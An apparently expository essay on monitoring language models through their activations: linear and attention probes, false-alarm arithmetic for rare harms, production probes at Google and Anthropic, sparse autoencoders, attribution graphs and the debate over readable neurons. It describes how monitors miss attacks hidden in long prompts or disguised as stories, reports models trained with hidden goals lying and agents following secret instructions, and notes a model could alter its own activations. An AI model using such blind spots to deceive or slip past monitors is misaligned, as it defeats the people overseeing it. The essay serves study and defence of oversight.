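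McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues compared these pooling rules in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), using probes to find conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They had GPT-4o write and label the training examples, and trained the probes on layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the probes on six other datasets, mostly written by people, including medical dialogues and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The attention probe did best in development, but only slightly better than a plain mean.

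The best probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a random high-stakes conversation scores higher than a random low-stakes one, counting a tie as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The probes did about as well as a separate language model with 8 to 12 billion weights reading the conversations, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate that they used about a millionth of the computation. A rough count agrees with this estimate. For each token, a linear probe on one layer of Llama needs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, or about 16,000 operations. A language model needs about two operations per weight per token, so a monitor with 8 billion weights needs 16 billion. This comparison leaves out the computation that produces the activations, which is fair only if Llama is already processing the conversation.

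AUROC measures how well a probe ranks texts, but a company must also pick a threshold for raising an alarm. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 1 percent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55 percent. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither would be good enough as the only safeguard if each false alarm affected a user.

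### One bad exchange in 100,000

Even a much better probe would produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. McKenzie and colleagues tested on sets that were half high-stakes and half low-stakes, but real traffic is not evenly split. Suppose that one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and that a probe catches 95 percent of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, it would catch 9 or 10 of the 10 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

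More generally, if a share *r* of exchanges is harmful, the share of alarms that are real is:

*r* × catch rate / (*r* × catch rate + (1 − *r*) × false-positive rate)

When *r* is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false-positive rate. For half the alarms in this example to be real, that rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.001 percent. Raising the catch rate from 95 to 100 percent would add half a true alarm per million exchanges.

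This is why researchers increasingly report how much a detector catches at a very low false-positive rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) does so for detectors of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. The paper acknowledges that its tests, like many such tests, favor the detector because each threshold was chosen using the same harmless texts that were then used for testing. A company has to set the threshold before it sees the traffic.

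A second check can make the alarms usable. The probe passes everything it flags to a slower and better monitor, usually a language model, and the system raises an alarm only if both flag the exchange. How much this helps depends on whether the two monitors make the same mistakes. The table continues the example with a second monitor that confirms 95 percent of the harmful exchanges it sees.

| Per million exchanges | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
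|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1 percent |
| Second monitor wrongly confirms 1 percent of the probe's false alarms | 9.0 | 100 | 8 percent |
| Second monitor wrongly confirms 20 percent of them | 9.0 | 2,000 | 0.4 percent |

People could plausibly review 109 cases by hand. If the texts that mislead the probe also tend to mislead the language model, they would have 2,000 to review and would struggle.

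A second monitor can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe let through, so engineers set the probe's threshold low. This produces many more false alarms at this stage, but each one uses only some computing time. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that their probe would make a reasonable first filter at false-positive rates of 20 to 40 percent. In their own two-stage tests, they instead sent only the exchanges with middling probe scores to a language model and averaged its score with the probe's. With some of the language models they tried, this was as accurate as having the language model check every exchange, and it used a half to a third of the computation.

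### Probes on Gemini and Claude

Google DeepMind's engineers faced a different problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, using short prompts. But Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so an attacker can hide a request in a large amount of code. To imitate this, the team put harmful requests before, after or between whole code repositories. They also made harmless prompts of the same kind, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

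| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.13 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Attention probe | 87.88 percent | 0.0 percent |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.34 percent | 1.17 percent |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4 percent | 7.76 percent |
| Attention probe with a moving window | 3.03 percent | 1.23 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.06 percent | 0.7 percent |

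Taking the mean diluted the harmful tokens almost completely, as in the 1,000-token example but on a much larger scale. The attention probe also failed, because it still averages over every token. Training it on long prompts solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. Changing the pooling rule was cheaper. MultiMax, one of the team's new designs, gives each token several scores, takes the highest value of each score across the prompt, and adds these maxima. It missed almost no harmful prompts but flagged too many harmless ones. The ten-token moving window balanced the two kinds of error better, and the team chose it for further tests. AlphaEvolve, a language-model system, automatically searched through about 2,500 designs and independently arrived at some similar to MultiMax.

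When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, since attacks are very rare. They also combined the chosen probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the probe's result when its score was clearly low or clearly high, and sent the cases in between to Flash. When about 8 percent of cases went to Flash, the combination made fewer errors in the test than either method alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. The error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy is much less certain than the saving.

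Disguised attacks remained hard to detect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as parts of a story, the chosen probe missed 42 percent of them and Flash missed 21 percent. Google nevertheless used what the team had learned to deploy probes against cyber misuse in Gemini.

Anthropic's system looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's probes read only the user's input, but Anthropic's system also checks the answer as the model writes it, which complicates training. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two conversations with the same innocent opening, one of which later turns harmful. Because the label applies to the whole conversation, ordinary training would push the probe towards assigning a 0.5 probability of harm to the harmless opening. The team instead gave more weight in training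 to the tokens where the probe's score was highest. The probe could then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while training heavily penalised a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation. The team also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token couldn't stop an answer.

The probe read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and did worse when it read fewer. About 1.4 percent of the prompts in a collection of known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) got past it. A separate language model trained for the task did only slightly better. The probe's scores also matched that model's less closely than the scores of two such language models matched each other. This matters for the second check because monitors that make different mistakes share fewer false alarms.

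In the final system, a probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the system refuses. Anthropic ran it on real traffic for a month as a shadow deployment, scoring exchanges without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and the complete system would have refused 0.05 percent. A single language-model classifier on all traffic refused slightly less, 0.038 percent, but used about 40 times as much computation. Paid testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the new system. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight of the test's target questions.

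A refusal rate of 0.05 percent is 500 refusals per million exchanges. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, at most 10 of those refusals would be correct. Refusing at least 490 harmless requests may be justified to keep someone from building a weapon, but accusing a user of a crime because of an alarm would require much stronger evidence.

### False alarms over a long task

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a monitor that checks every step could raise a false alarm at any of them. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that if a probe wrongly flags a share *p* of safe steps, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the probe wrongly flags 5 percent of safe steps, that chance is 40 percent over 10 steps and 64 percent over 20. Mistakes within one task are unlikely to be fully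 independent, so the real chance may be lower, but engineers can't calculate it from the per-step rate alone.

Gao argues that a company should therefore set its false-alarm limit for whole tasks, which are what people have to review or interrupt. It should also test the threshold on tasks that weren't used to build the probe. If a threshold would flag 5 percent of safe tasks, the chance that 59 independent safe tasks all stay below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. An engineer who sets the threshold at the highest score among 59 safe tasks can therefore be 95 percent confident of keeping false alarms to 5 percent or less. Fifty-nine is the smallest number of tasks that allows this confidence. By the same formula, a limit of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 safe tasks. A probe that meets its false-alarm limit may still miss the behavior it was built to detect.

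Gao then applied these rules to four sets of data. One was AgentDojo, a test in which agents read text containing prompt injections. The probes were given activations from a model with 7 billion weights, recorded just after it had read the injected text, and predicted whether it would follow the hidden instruction. The agent attempted each case ten times, and one probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over the individual attempts. But at a threshold set to allow false alarms in 5 percent of cases, that probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction.

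These results are compatible because AUROC counts every pair of attempts equally, including the many easy ones, while the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring safe attempts. With ten attempts per case, a very high score on a safe attempt is more likely, and a handful of such scores can push the threshold above nearly all the dangerous attempts. The threshold for Gao's main probe on the same data was meant to allow false alarms in 10 percent of cases, but the probe raised them in 18.7 percent of test cases, probably because those cases differed from the ones used to set the threshold.

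The study is small. Gao had required at least 40 dangerous cases for a proper test of AgentDojo and got 38. Another data set had only 23 safe cases for setting a threshold, so Gao reported no alarm results for that set. Results were better on a set of high-stakes inputs, where a monitor combining activations with features of the text caught 64 percent of positive cases while flagging under 1 percent of the others. Gao claims only that a good AUROC doesn't show that a probe will work as an alarm, not that probes generally fail.

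### Do activations reveal more than the text?

The weights and the text determine the activations, so engineers can recompute them. Gao points out that a monitor with unlimited computing power and all the information the model used can therefore do at least as well as one that sees only the activations. In practice computing power is limited, and a probe may still find in the activations what another program would need a lot of computation to extract from the text.

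Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested how much monitors benefit from having the activations from the original run. They gave four open models, with 12 to 32 billion weights, stories in which people asked whether they themselves had behaved badly, along with a hint about which answer the user preferred. The monitor's task was to detect whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. These monitors were more elaborate than linear probes. Each was a small set of extra weights that the model used only after the conversation had ended, to answer a yes-or-no question about it.

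The team trained some monitors on the original activations and others on activations from altered versions of the same conversation. One version paraphrased the user's story, another put the original words into a single message, and a third added an instruction at the start. Monitors trained on the original activations reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Those whose version kept the exact words reached 0.95 to 0.97, and those with a paraphrase reached 0.87 to 0.91. Across this task and a second one about prompt injection, the original activations beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. The advantage was larger for stories where paraphrasing changed how the model responded to the hint. The details of a particular run may matter most in those cases.

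In all these comparisons the same model processed the altered text, so they show that the exact run adds little but leave open how much the model's own weights contribute. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. It used two models that researchers had trained to have different hidden goals, and had both deny having one particular goal. The denial was a lie from one model and true from the other, but the visible text had the same structure. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and at a threshold fixed in advance it caught 94 percent of the lies with 3 percent false alarms. A monitor that reads only the text could not do this, however capable, because the difference is in the weights and affects the activations only when the model runs.

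The same study tested agents that had secret instructions to do something the user hadn't asked for. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the agent's answer themselves, once as "No" and once as "Yes". The alarm signal was the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. On 14 scenarios from a test called SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor. However, the text monitors were not given the agent's written reasoning, and the study left out some of the strongest commercial models because they refused too many of the requests. The probe's small lead is therefore weak evidence that it is more accurate, but it also took far less compute to run.

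### What a probe can't find

A probe learns whatever separates the examples labelled 1 from those labelled 0, which may not be what the engineer intended. McKenzie and colleagues' probe for high-stakes prompts flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not after they removed the word "emergency". It also missed prompts advocating "responsible money laundering". Certain words in the training examples tended to go with high or low stakes, and the probe learned some of these associations even though the team had tried to filter them out. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

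The labels limit a probe too. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data in that study, so a probe could score well by reproducing the way GPT-4o classifies high stakes. People who checked a sample mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels, which makes this less worrying, but they disagreed with one another about unclear cases.

Deception is harder to label, because a statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 conversations, half of them containing a false statement, and relied mainly on cases where the falsehood is evident from the conversation. In many of these, the assistant gives an honest or dishonest answer and then truthfully or falsely claims to have been accurate. The resulting labels have an estimated error rate of 0.74 percent. But the probe learns to detect statements that the model takes to be false, and the researchers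 do not claim that it detects intentions or true statements chosen to mislead. Most of the conversations are also artificial, and only 5.5 percent include written reasoning.

Engineers may have very few real examples of the most worrying behavior. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with between 1 and 10 examples of spam or dishonest answers. Using every available harmless example, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty, worked better than using equal numbers of harmless and harmful examples, and raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05. Adding spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. But when the artificial examples outnumbered the real ones by 10 or 20 to one, the probes got worse, apparently because they were learning the language model's writing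 style.

Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim doubt that the results would carry over to new and complicated kinds of misbehavior. Engineers would have no good way to check further examples if the misbehaving system were the only one that could write them. A probe may also stop working when the company updates the model, or if a model learns to alter its own activations.

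Someone has to decide beforehand what each of these probes should detect. McKenzie and colleagues warn that choosing the concepts and collecting examples of each takes a lot of work, and that a company may overlook a concept that matters. No probe will flag a danger that nobody thought of, even if the recording contains clear signs of it.

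## Can a recording be broken down into separate concepts?

To discover concepts that nobody thought to train a probe for, researchers need to split a list of activations into parts and work out what each part represents. Single neurons are the obvious parts to try, but for several years most of the field believed they were too muddled to interpret, so researchers trained a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to do the splitting. Since October 2026, they have argued over whether they gave up on neurons too early.

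### Why one neuron responds to several things

To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the inputs that make it respond most strongly and look for what they have in common. This sometimes works very well. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes a scene-classifying network in which single neurons detect planes, heads or fur. Removing its "snow" neuron cut its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percent. The paper also describes a search through language models by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who found single neurons in the middle layers that detect things like Python code. In the early layers, however, they found neurons that each responded to several different rare phrases.

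Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image network that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post for general readers, gives the usual explanation. If each neuron represented one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could hold at most 1,000 concepts, and it would need many of those just to represent dogs accurately. It could hold far more through superposition, in which each concept is a pattern across several neurons and the patterns overlap.

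A toy model with two neurons and three concepts shows how it works. Suppose training has given each concept a direction, with 120 degrees between any two:

dogs = (1, 0)

music = (−0.5, 0.866)

tax = (−0.5, −0.866)

When a text involves several concepts, the model adds their directions together. To read one concept back, an engineer multiplies the state by that concept's direction, number by number, and adds up the products, as a linear probe does. The engineer then replaces any negative result with zero. For a text about dogs alone, the readings are 1 for dogs and −0.5 for each of the other concepts, so replacing the negatives correctly leaves 1 for dogs and 0 for the rest.

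| The text is about | State of the two neurons | Dogs | Music | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs and music | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dogs, music and tax | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two concepts are active, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, the directions cancel and every reading is 0, so the text appears to be about none of them. Someone who watched only the first neuron would see 1 for dogs and −0.5 for both music and tax, and would reasonably call the neuron polysemantic.

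Real models have many more dimensions. In Llama's 8,192 dimensions, two random directions overlap by about 1/√8,192, or 0.011, so one extra active concept changes a reading by about 1 percent. The errors from 100 extra concepts partly cancel and typically total about √100 × 0.011, or 0.11, which is tolerable. With 10,000 extra concepts, the error would be about 1.1, larger than the reading itself. So superposition can store an enormous number of concepts if only a small share are active at once.

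### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder takes advantage of that condition. Researchers first choose the size of a dictionary, which has many more entries than the model has dimensions. Each entry will become a feature. The autoencoder then processes one list of activations, *h*, in two stages.

The encoder gives every entry *j* a strength:

*f*ⱼ = max(0, *e*ⱼ · *h* + *b*ⱼ)

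This is a linear probe for each entry, with negative results set to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the strengths alone. Each entry has its own direction, *d*ⱼ, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant list *c*:

*ĥ* = *c* + Σⱼ *f*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Training adjusts *e*, *b*, *d* and *c* to make the following as small as possible, averaged over a huge number of tokens:

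‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ. The penalty makes training favour descriptions that use few entries. Without it, the autoencoder could spread each list over thousands of entries, and people would learn nothing from reading them. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest *k* entries for each token.

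In the toy model, an autoencoder that had learned the three directions exactly would assign a text about dogs and music strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Its decoder would rebuild the recording as (0.25, 0.433), which points in the right direction but is half as long as the original.

Features are learned without labels, so a person or a language model names each one after training by reading the passages where it is strongest. Researchers can check the name by changing the feature's strength and watching what the model writes. Anthropic did this in 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) recounts Anthropic's announcement that it had found millions of features in one layer, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified that feature, Claude mentioned the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant.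 This is better evidence than the passages alone, because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

*Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, a contemporary post about the study, called it a big deal that the method can surprise researchers. The dictionary may contain an entry that nobody would have thought to look for.

Running the encoder on each token gives a feature log. For the words "Your account is locked", part of an imaginary log might look like this:

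| Token | Active features and their strengths |
|---|---|
| Your | formal email 2.3, addressing a customer 1.1 |
| account | banking 3.0, addressing a customer 1.4 |
| locked | urgency 2.6, banking 1.9, online fraud 0.8 |

The log would be fairly compact. If 100 features were active on each token, and each took 6 bytes to store its number and strength, a token would need 600 bytes, against about 16,000 for the raw activations of one Llama layer. But to compute the log, the encoder of a million-feature dictionary for that layer needs about 16 billion operations per token, a million times as many as one linear probe and roughly 12 percent of what Llama itself uses.

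An engineer could tell from the log that the text concerns banking and fraud, but not whether the model was writing a phishing email or warning someone about one. Chalmers (2025) makes the same point in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* with the concepts "kill" and "humans", which could both be active in "Kill humans" and in "Don't kill humans".

### What a feature log misses

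The rebuilt activations never match the real ones exactly, and the penalty for using features makes some of the difference unavoidable. Suppose a token has a single active concept of strength 1. Training minimises (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, where *f* is the feature's value and λ sets the size of the penalty. This is smallest when *f* = 1 − λ/2, so if λ is 0.2, the feature reads 0.9 and a tenth of the concept goes unrecorded. Lowering λ reduces this loss but makes more features active, so the log is harder to read. Engineers can save the remainder separately, but that adds another list of 8,192 unlabelled numbers. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page on interpretability, says the various pressures towards sparsity sound reasonable but raises faithfulness to the original model as a problem with them.

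A dictionary may have no entry for a rare concept. Training rewards features for reducing the average error, and a feature for a concept that appears in one token out of a billion barely reduces it. A dictionary trained on the 3 billion tokens that Goodfire recorded from Kimi K2 Thinking would have about three examples of that concept to learn from. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah's suggestion that much of what is in a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Missing rare concepts is a problem for safety because the plans that engineers most want to find may also be the rarest.

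A concept can have its own dictionary entry and still be missing from the log when it appears in a text. Suppose a text about invoice fraud activates "fraud" and "invoices", each with strength 1, and that the two directions are perpendicular. Using both entries incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single "invoice fraud" entry that points halfway between them can rebuild the same activations with a strength of √2, for a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined entry, and the general "fraud" feature may stay inactive. A monitor that watched only that feature would then miss invoice fraud. Larger dictionaries have more room for specialised entries, so a concept that has one entry in a small dictionary may be split among dozens in a large one.

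Two training runs may also divide the concepts differently, just as dogs can be sorted by breed or by size, and both schemes may give short descriptions. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of the field, reports that different teams get different maps of features, that the labels are often vague, and that simpler methods do about as well. The last finding is not very surprising, because engineers who have labelled examples of fraud can use a probe to search the whole space for the direction that best separates them. A feature log is useful only if the dictionary already contains a suitable entry and the encoder kept the relevant details.

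Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. They found that the usual overall scores are often not enough to show whether a dictionary has captured anything the network learned. Some features of trained models clearly do reflect learned computation, but each one needs its own test. When engineers don't know what to look for, they could still use the method to get ideas about what a model is representing, then train a probe for anything that looks worrying.

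### How attribution graphs connect features

A feature log lists which features were active but doesn't show how they led to the answer. In 2025, two papers from Anthropic, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, described a method for adding the connections between features. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features strengthened which others in producing one particular output.

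Researchers first train a network, related to the sparse autoencoder, to replace the feed-forward steps. It takes the input to those steps and predicts their output using a short list of features. The researchers then run the prompt, freeze the attention pattern from the original run, and calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. That contribution is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. They delete the weak connections because the full graph would be too large to read. Where the replacement's output differs from the real model's, an error node in the graph makes up the difference.

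Suppose a model completes "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is" with "Paris". It may have identified the country as France and then retrieved France's capital, or it may just associate the Eiffel Tower with Paris. The text would be the same in both cases, and a feature log might show "Eiffel Tower", "France" and "Paris" either way. Now suppose the "Paris" feature receives a total input of 3.0, with 1.8 coming directly from "Eiffel Tower", 0.6 from "France", 0.3 from "capital" and 0.3 from error nodes. By this account, 60 percent of the input comes from the simple association.

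Researchers can test this by switching off "France" in the real model. If the graph is right, support for "Paris" should fall by about a fifth. If the model stops answering "Paris" altogether, the graph has probably missed something important. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the method on a mechanism researchers already know, so they can compare the graph with the right answer, as Jonas and Kording did with their microprocessor.

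An attribution graph covers one answer to one prompt, and the model may answer a different question about Paris by a different route. The method freezes the attention pattern, so it can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended to the first one. If much of the support for an answer comes from error nodes, the graph explains little. Attribution graphs are therefore better suited to investigating one strange answer than to monitoring millions of conversations.

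The graph has error nodes only because it describes a replacement for the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. It reports that neurons in the feed-forward steps are as sparse a set of parts as the features of a sparse autoencoder. If that holds generally, one of the main reasons for training a second network is much weaker.

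### The claim that neurons are readable after all

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, made a much broader claim on 15 October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and most of the field misread the cat-and-car neuron, which he had helped to popularise years earlier as an example of superposition. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car both have. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Those extra cases matter because, with enough imagination, people can find something in common between almost any two pictures. A good description should also predict how the neuron responds to pictures that weren't used to form it.

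Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and gradually takes on related ones. He describes a language neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it had combined unrelated things.

The two explanations make different predictions about small networks. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, a smaller network should be harder to read. Cammarata trained versions of the image network InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. The smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. He also found that almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were readable, but 99 to 100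 percent were after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. This is his best evidence, though it comes from image networks and depends on his own judgement of what counts as readable.

For language models he gives an estimate from Qwen3-32B, an open model. It counts "poles", because a neuron in most current models can produce positive or negative numbers, and the two may have different jobs. The neuron calculates

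*a* = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

where *x* is its input, *g* and *u* are lists of weights, and SiLU is a function that reduces negative numbers to nearly zero. The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed list, *w*, to the residual stream, so a positive *a* adds *w* and a negative one subtracts it. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He calls the audit preliminary and says that the numbers change with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as "one thing".

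In 2023 a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI interpreted only about 1.7 percent of neurons. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that this figure isn't directly comparable with the new 90 percent, because it comes from GPT-2 XL, a much weaker model. Hindustan Times gives a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern tools and judged that about 70 percent of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. Because the network was the same, the increase must come from better tools or an easier standard, and probably from both.

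### Testing the descriptions

Before this argument was made, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had published a description of each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. A language model that they had trained for the job wrote the descriptions, which were about as good as a human expert's by automated measures. Choi and colleagues work at Transluce, a research group that also includes some of Arora's team.

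*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the same model that is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", for John the Ripper and John the apostle. The neuron's automatic description, which covers when it is active, doesn't mention John. Cammarata gives a similar example of a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions because his tool analyzed only the preceding text. Often the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat".

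Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they contribute to the output. They used the Jacobian lens, which finds the internal patterns that make particular words more likely. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also addressed the objection that models spread facts over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

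In Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published on 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 percent. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

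AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. A separate model used the descriptions in three tests:

- Given a passage, it predicted whether the neuron would fire, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these simulated values in place of the real ones recovered 73 percent of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
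- It wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These are serious tests, because a vague description would fail them. But random text is an easy comparison, since most of it has nothing to do with the neuron. In ordinary use, 95 percent accuracy would still produce mostly false alarms if the neuron rarely fired, as happens with probes for rare attacks. If a neuron fired strongly in one passage out of 1,000, only about one in 50 of the passages picked out would really activate it. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their claim is more modest than the title of Cammarata's essay.

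### Why interpretability researchers are less excited

Some of the loudest praise came from people at OpenAI. One who posts as "roon" thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. According to a comment that thezvi quotes, interpretability researchers including Leo Gao say it's "fine". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

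Part of this dispute is about words. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that by 30 October Cammarata had revised his essay to clarify that the famous neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share. Being able to predict what the neuron will do next matters more than whether we call that one meaning or two. The tests by Tigges and colleagues are more useful here than the 90 percent estimate because they don't depend on how anyone counts meanings.

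Readable neurons also wouldn't remove superposition from the residual stream. In each layer of Llama 3.3 70B, 28,672 neurons write to the same 8,192 numbers in that stream, so their patterns must overlap even if each neuron has a single clear function. To avoid the overlap, engineers would need to record the neurons themselves. That record would show exactly what the feed-forward steps add, but it would be very long. Llama has about 2.3 million of these neurons, and if the strongest 7.8 percent mattered, as in the Qwen model, the log would contain around 180,000 entries per token.

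According to Hindustan Times, Nanda's more serious worry is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but can hardly guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The example is silly, but the problem is real because 2.3 million neurons can form about 2.6 trillion pairs, and a plan could easily involve more than two neurons.

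Cammarata answers that each neuron researchers explain limits what its neighbours can be doing, much as each solved word in a crossword helps with the others. He therefore thinks it may be easier to map a whole network than to pull out one concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller mechanisms. He calls the idea that this could be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative". Neither he nor Goodfire has yet mapped a whole language model this way and used the map to catch it deceiving someone.

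## Can a recording be translated into words?

Neurons and features are readable only after someone has labelled them. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that produce words directly from activations. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives a ranked list of single words, and a natural language autoencoder writes a few short paragraphs. Anthropic has used both to look for things that its Claude models represented but didn't write down.

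### How the Jacobian lens works

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal patterns that make a model more likely to write a particular word, immediately or later in the text. Slightly raising one number in a token's list at layer *k* affects the remaining layers and changes the last layer's lists for that token and later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, with a column for each number at layer *k* and a row for each number at the last layer.

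The table for a single prompt partly reflects what the model happened to be doing with that prompt. To find the general effects, the team averaged the tables over 1,000 prompts, and over every pair of a token *t* and a token *t′* at or after it:

*J*ₖ = average of ∂*h*(last layer, *t′*) / ∂*h*(layer *k*, *t*)

To read an activation, they multiply it by this table and then apply the model's own final step:

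scores = *W* · norm(*J*ₖ*h*ₖ)

Here norm rescales the list, and *W* is the table of weights that turns the model's last list into token scores. The highest-scoring words are the readout. Each row of *W* · *J*ₖ is the pattern for one word and works like the weights of a linear probe, but requires no labeled examples.

Suppose a toy model's state at each layer is a list of three numbers. At the last layer, the first number is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "ant". At a middle layer, suppose that raising the second number raises the final score for "spider" by the same amount, and raising the first does the same for "ant". The middle layer's pattern is then (0, 1, 0) for "spider" and (1, 0, 0) for "ant". Ignoring rescaling, a middle-layer state of (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) scores 0.9 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant". An older method, the logit lens, applies the last layer's scoring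 directly to the middle layer, so it would wrongly rank "ant" first.

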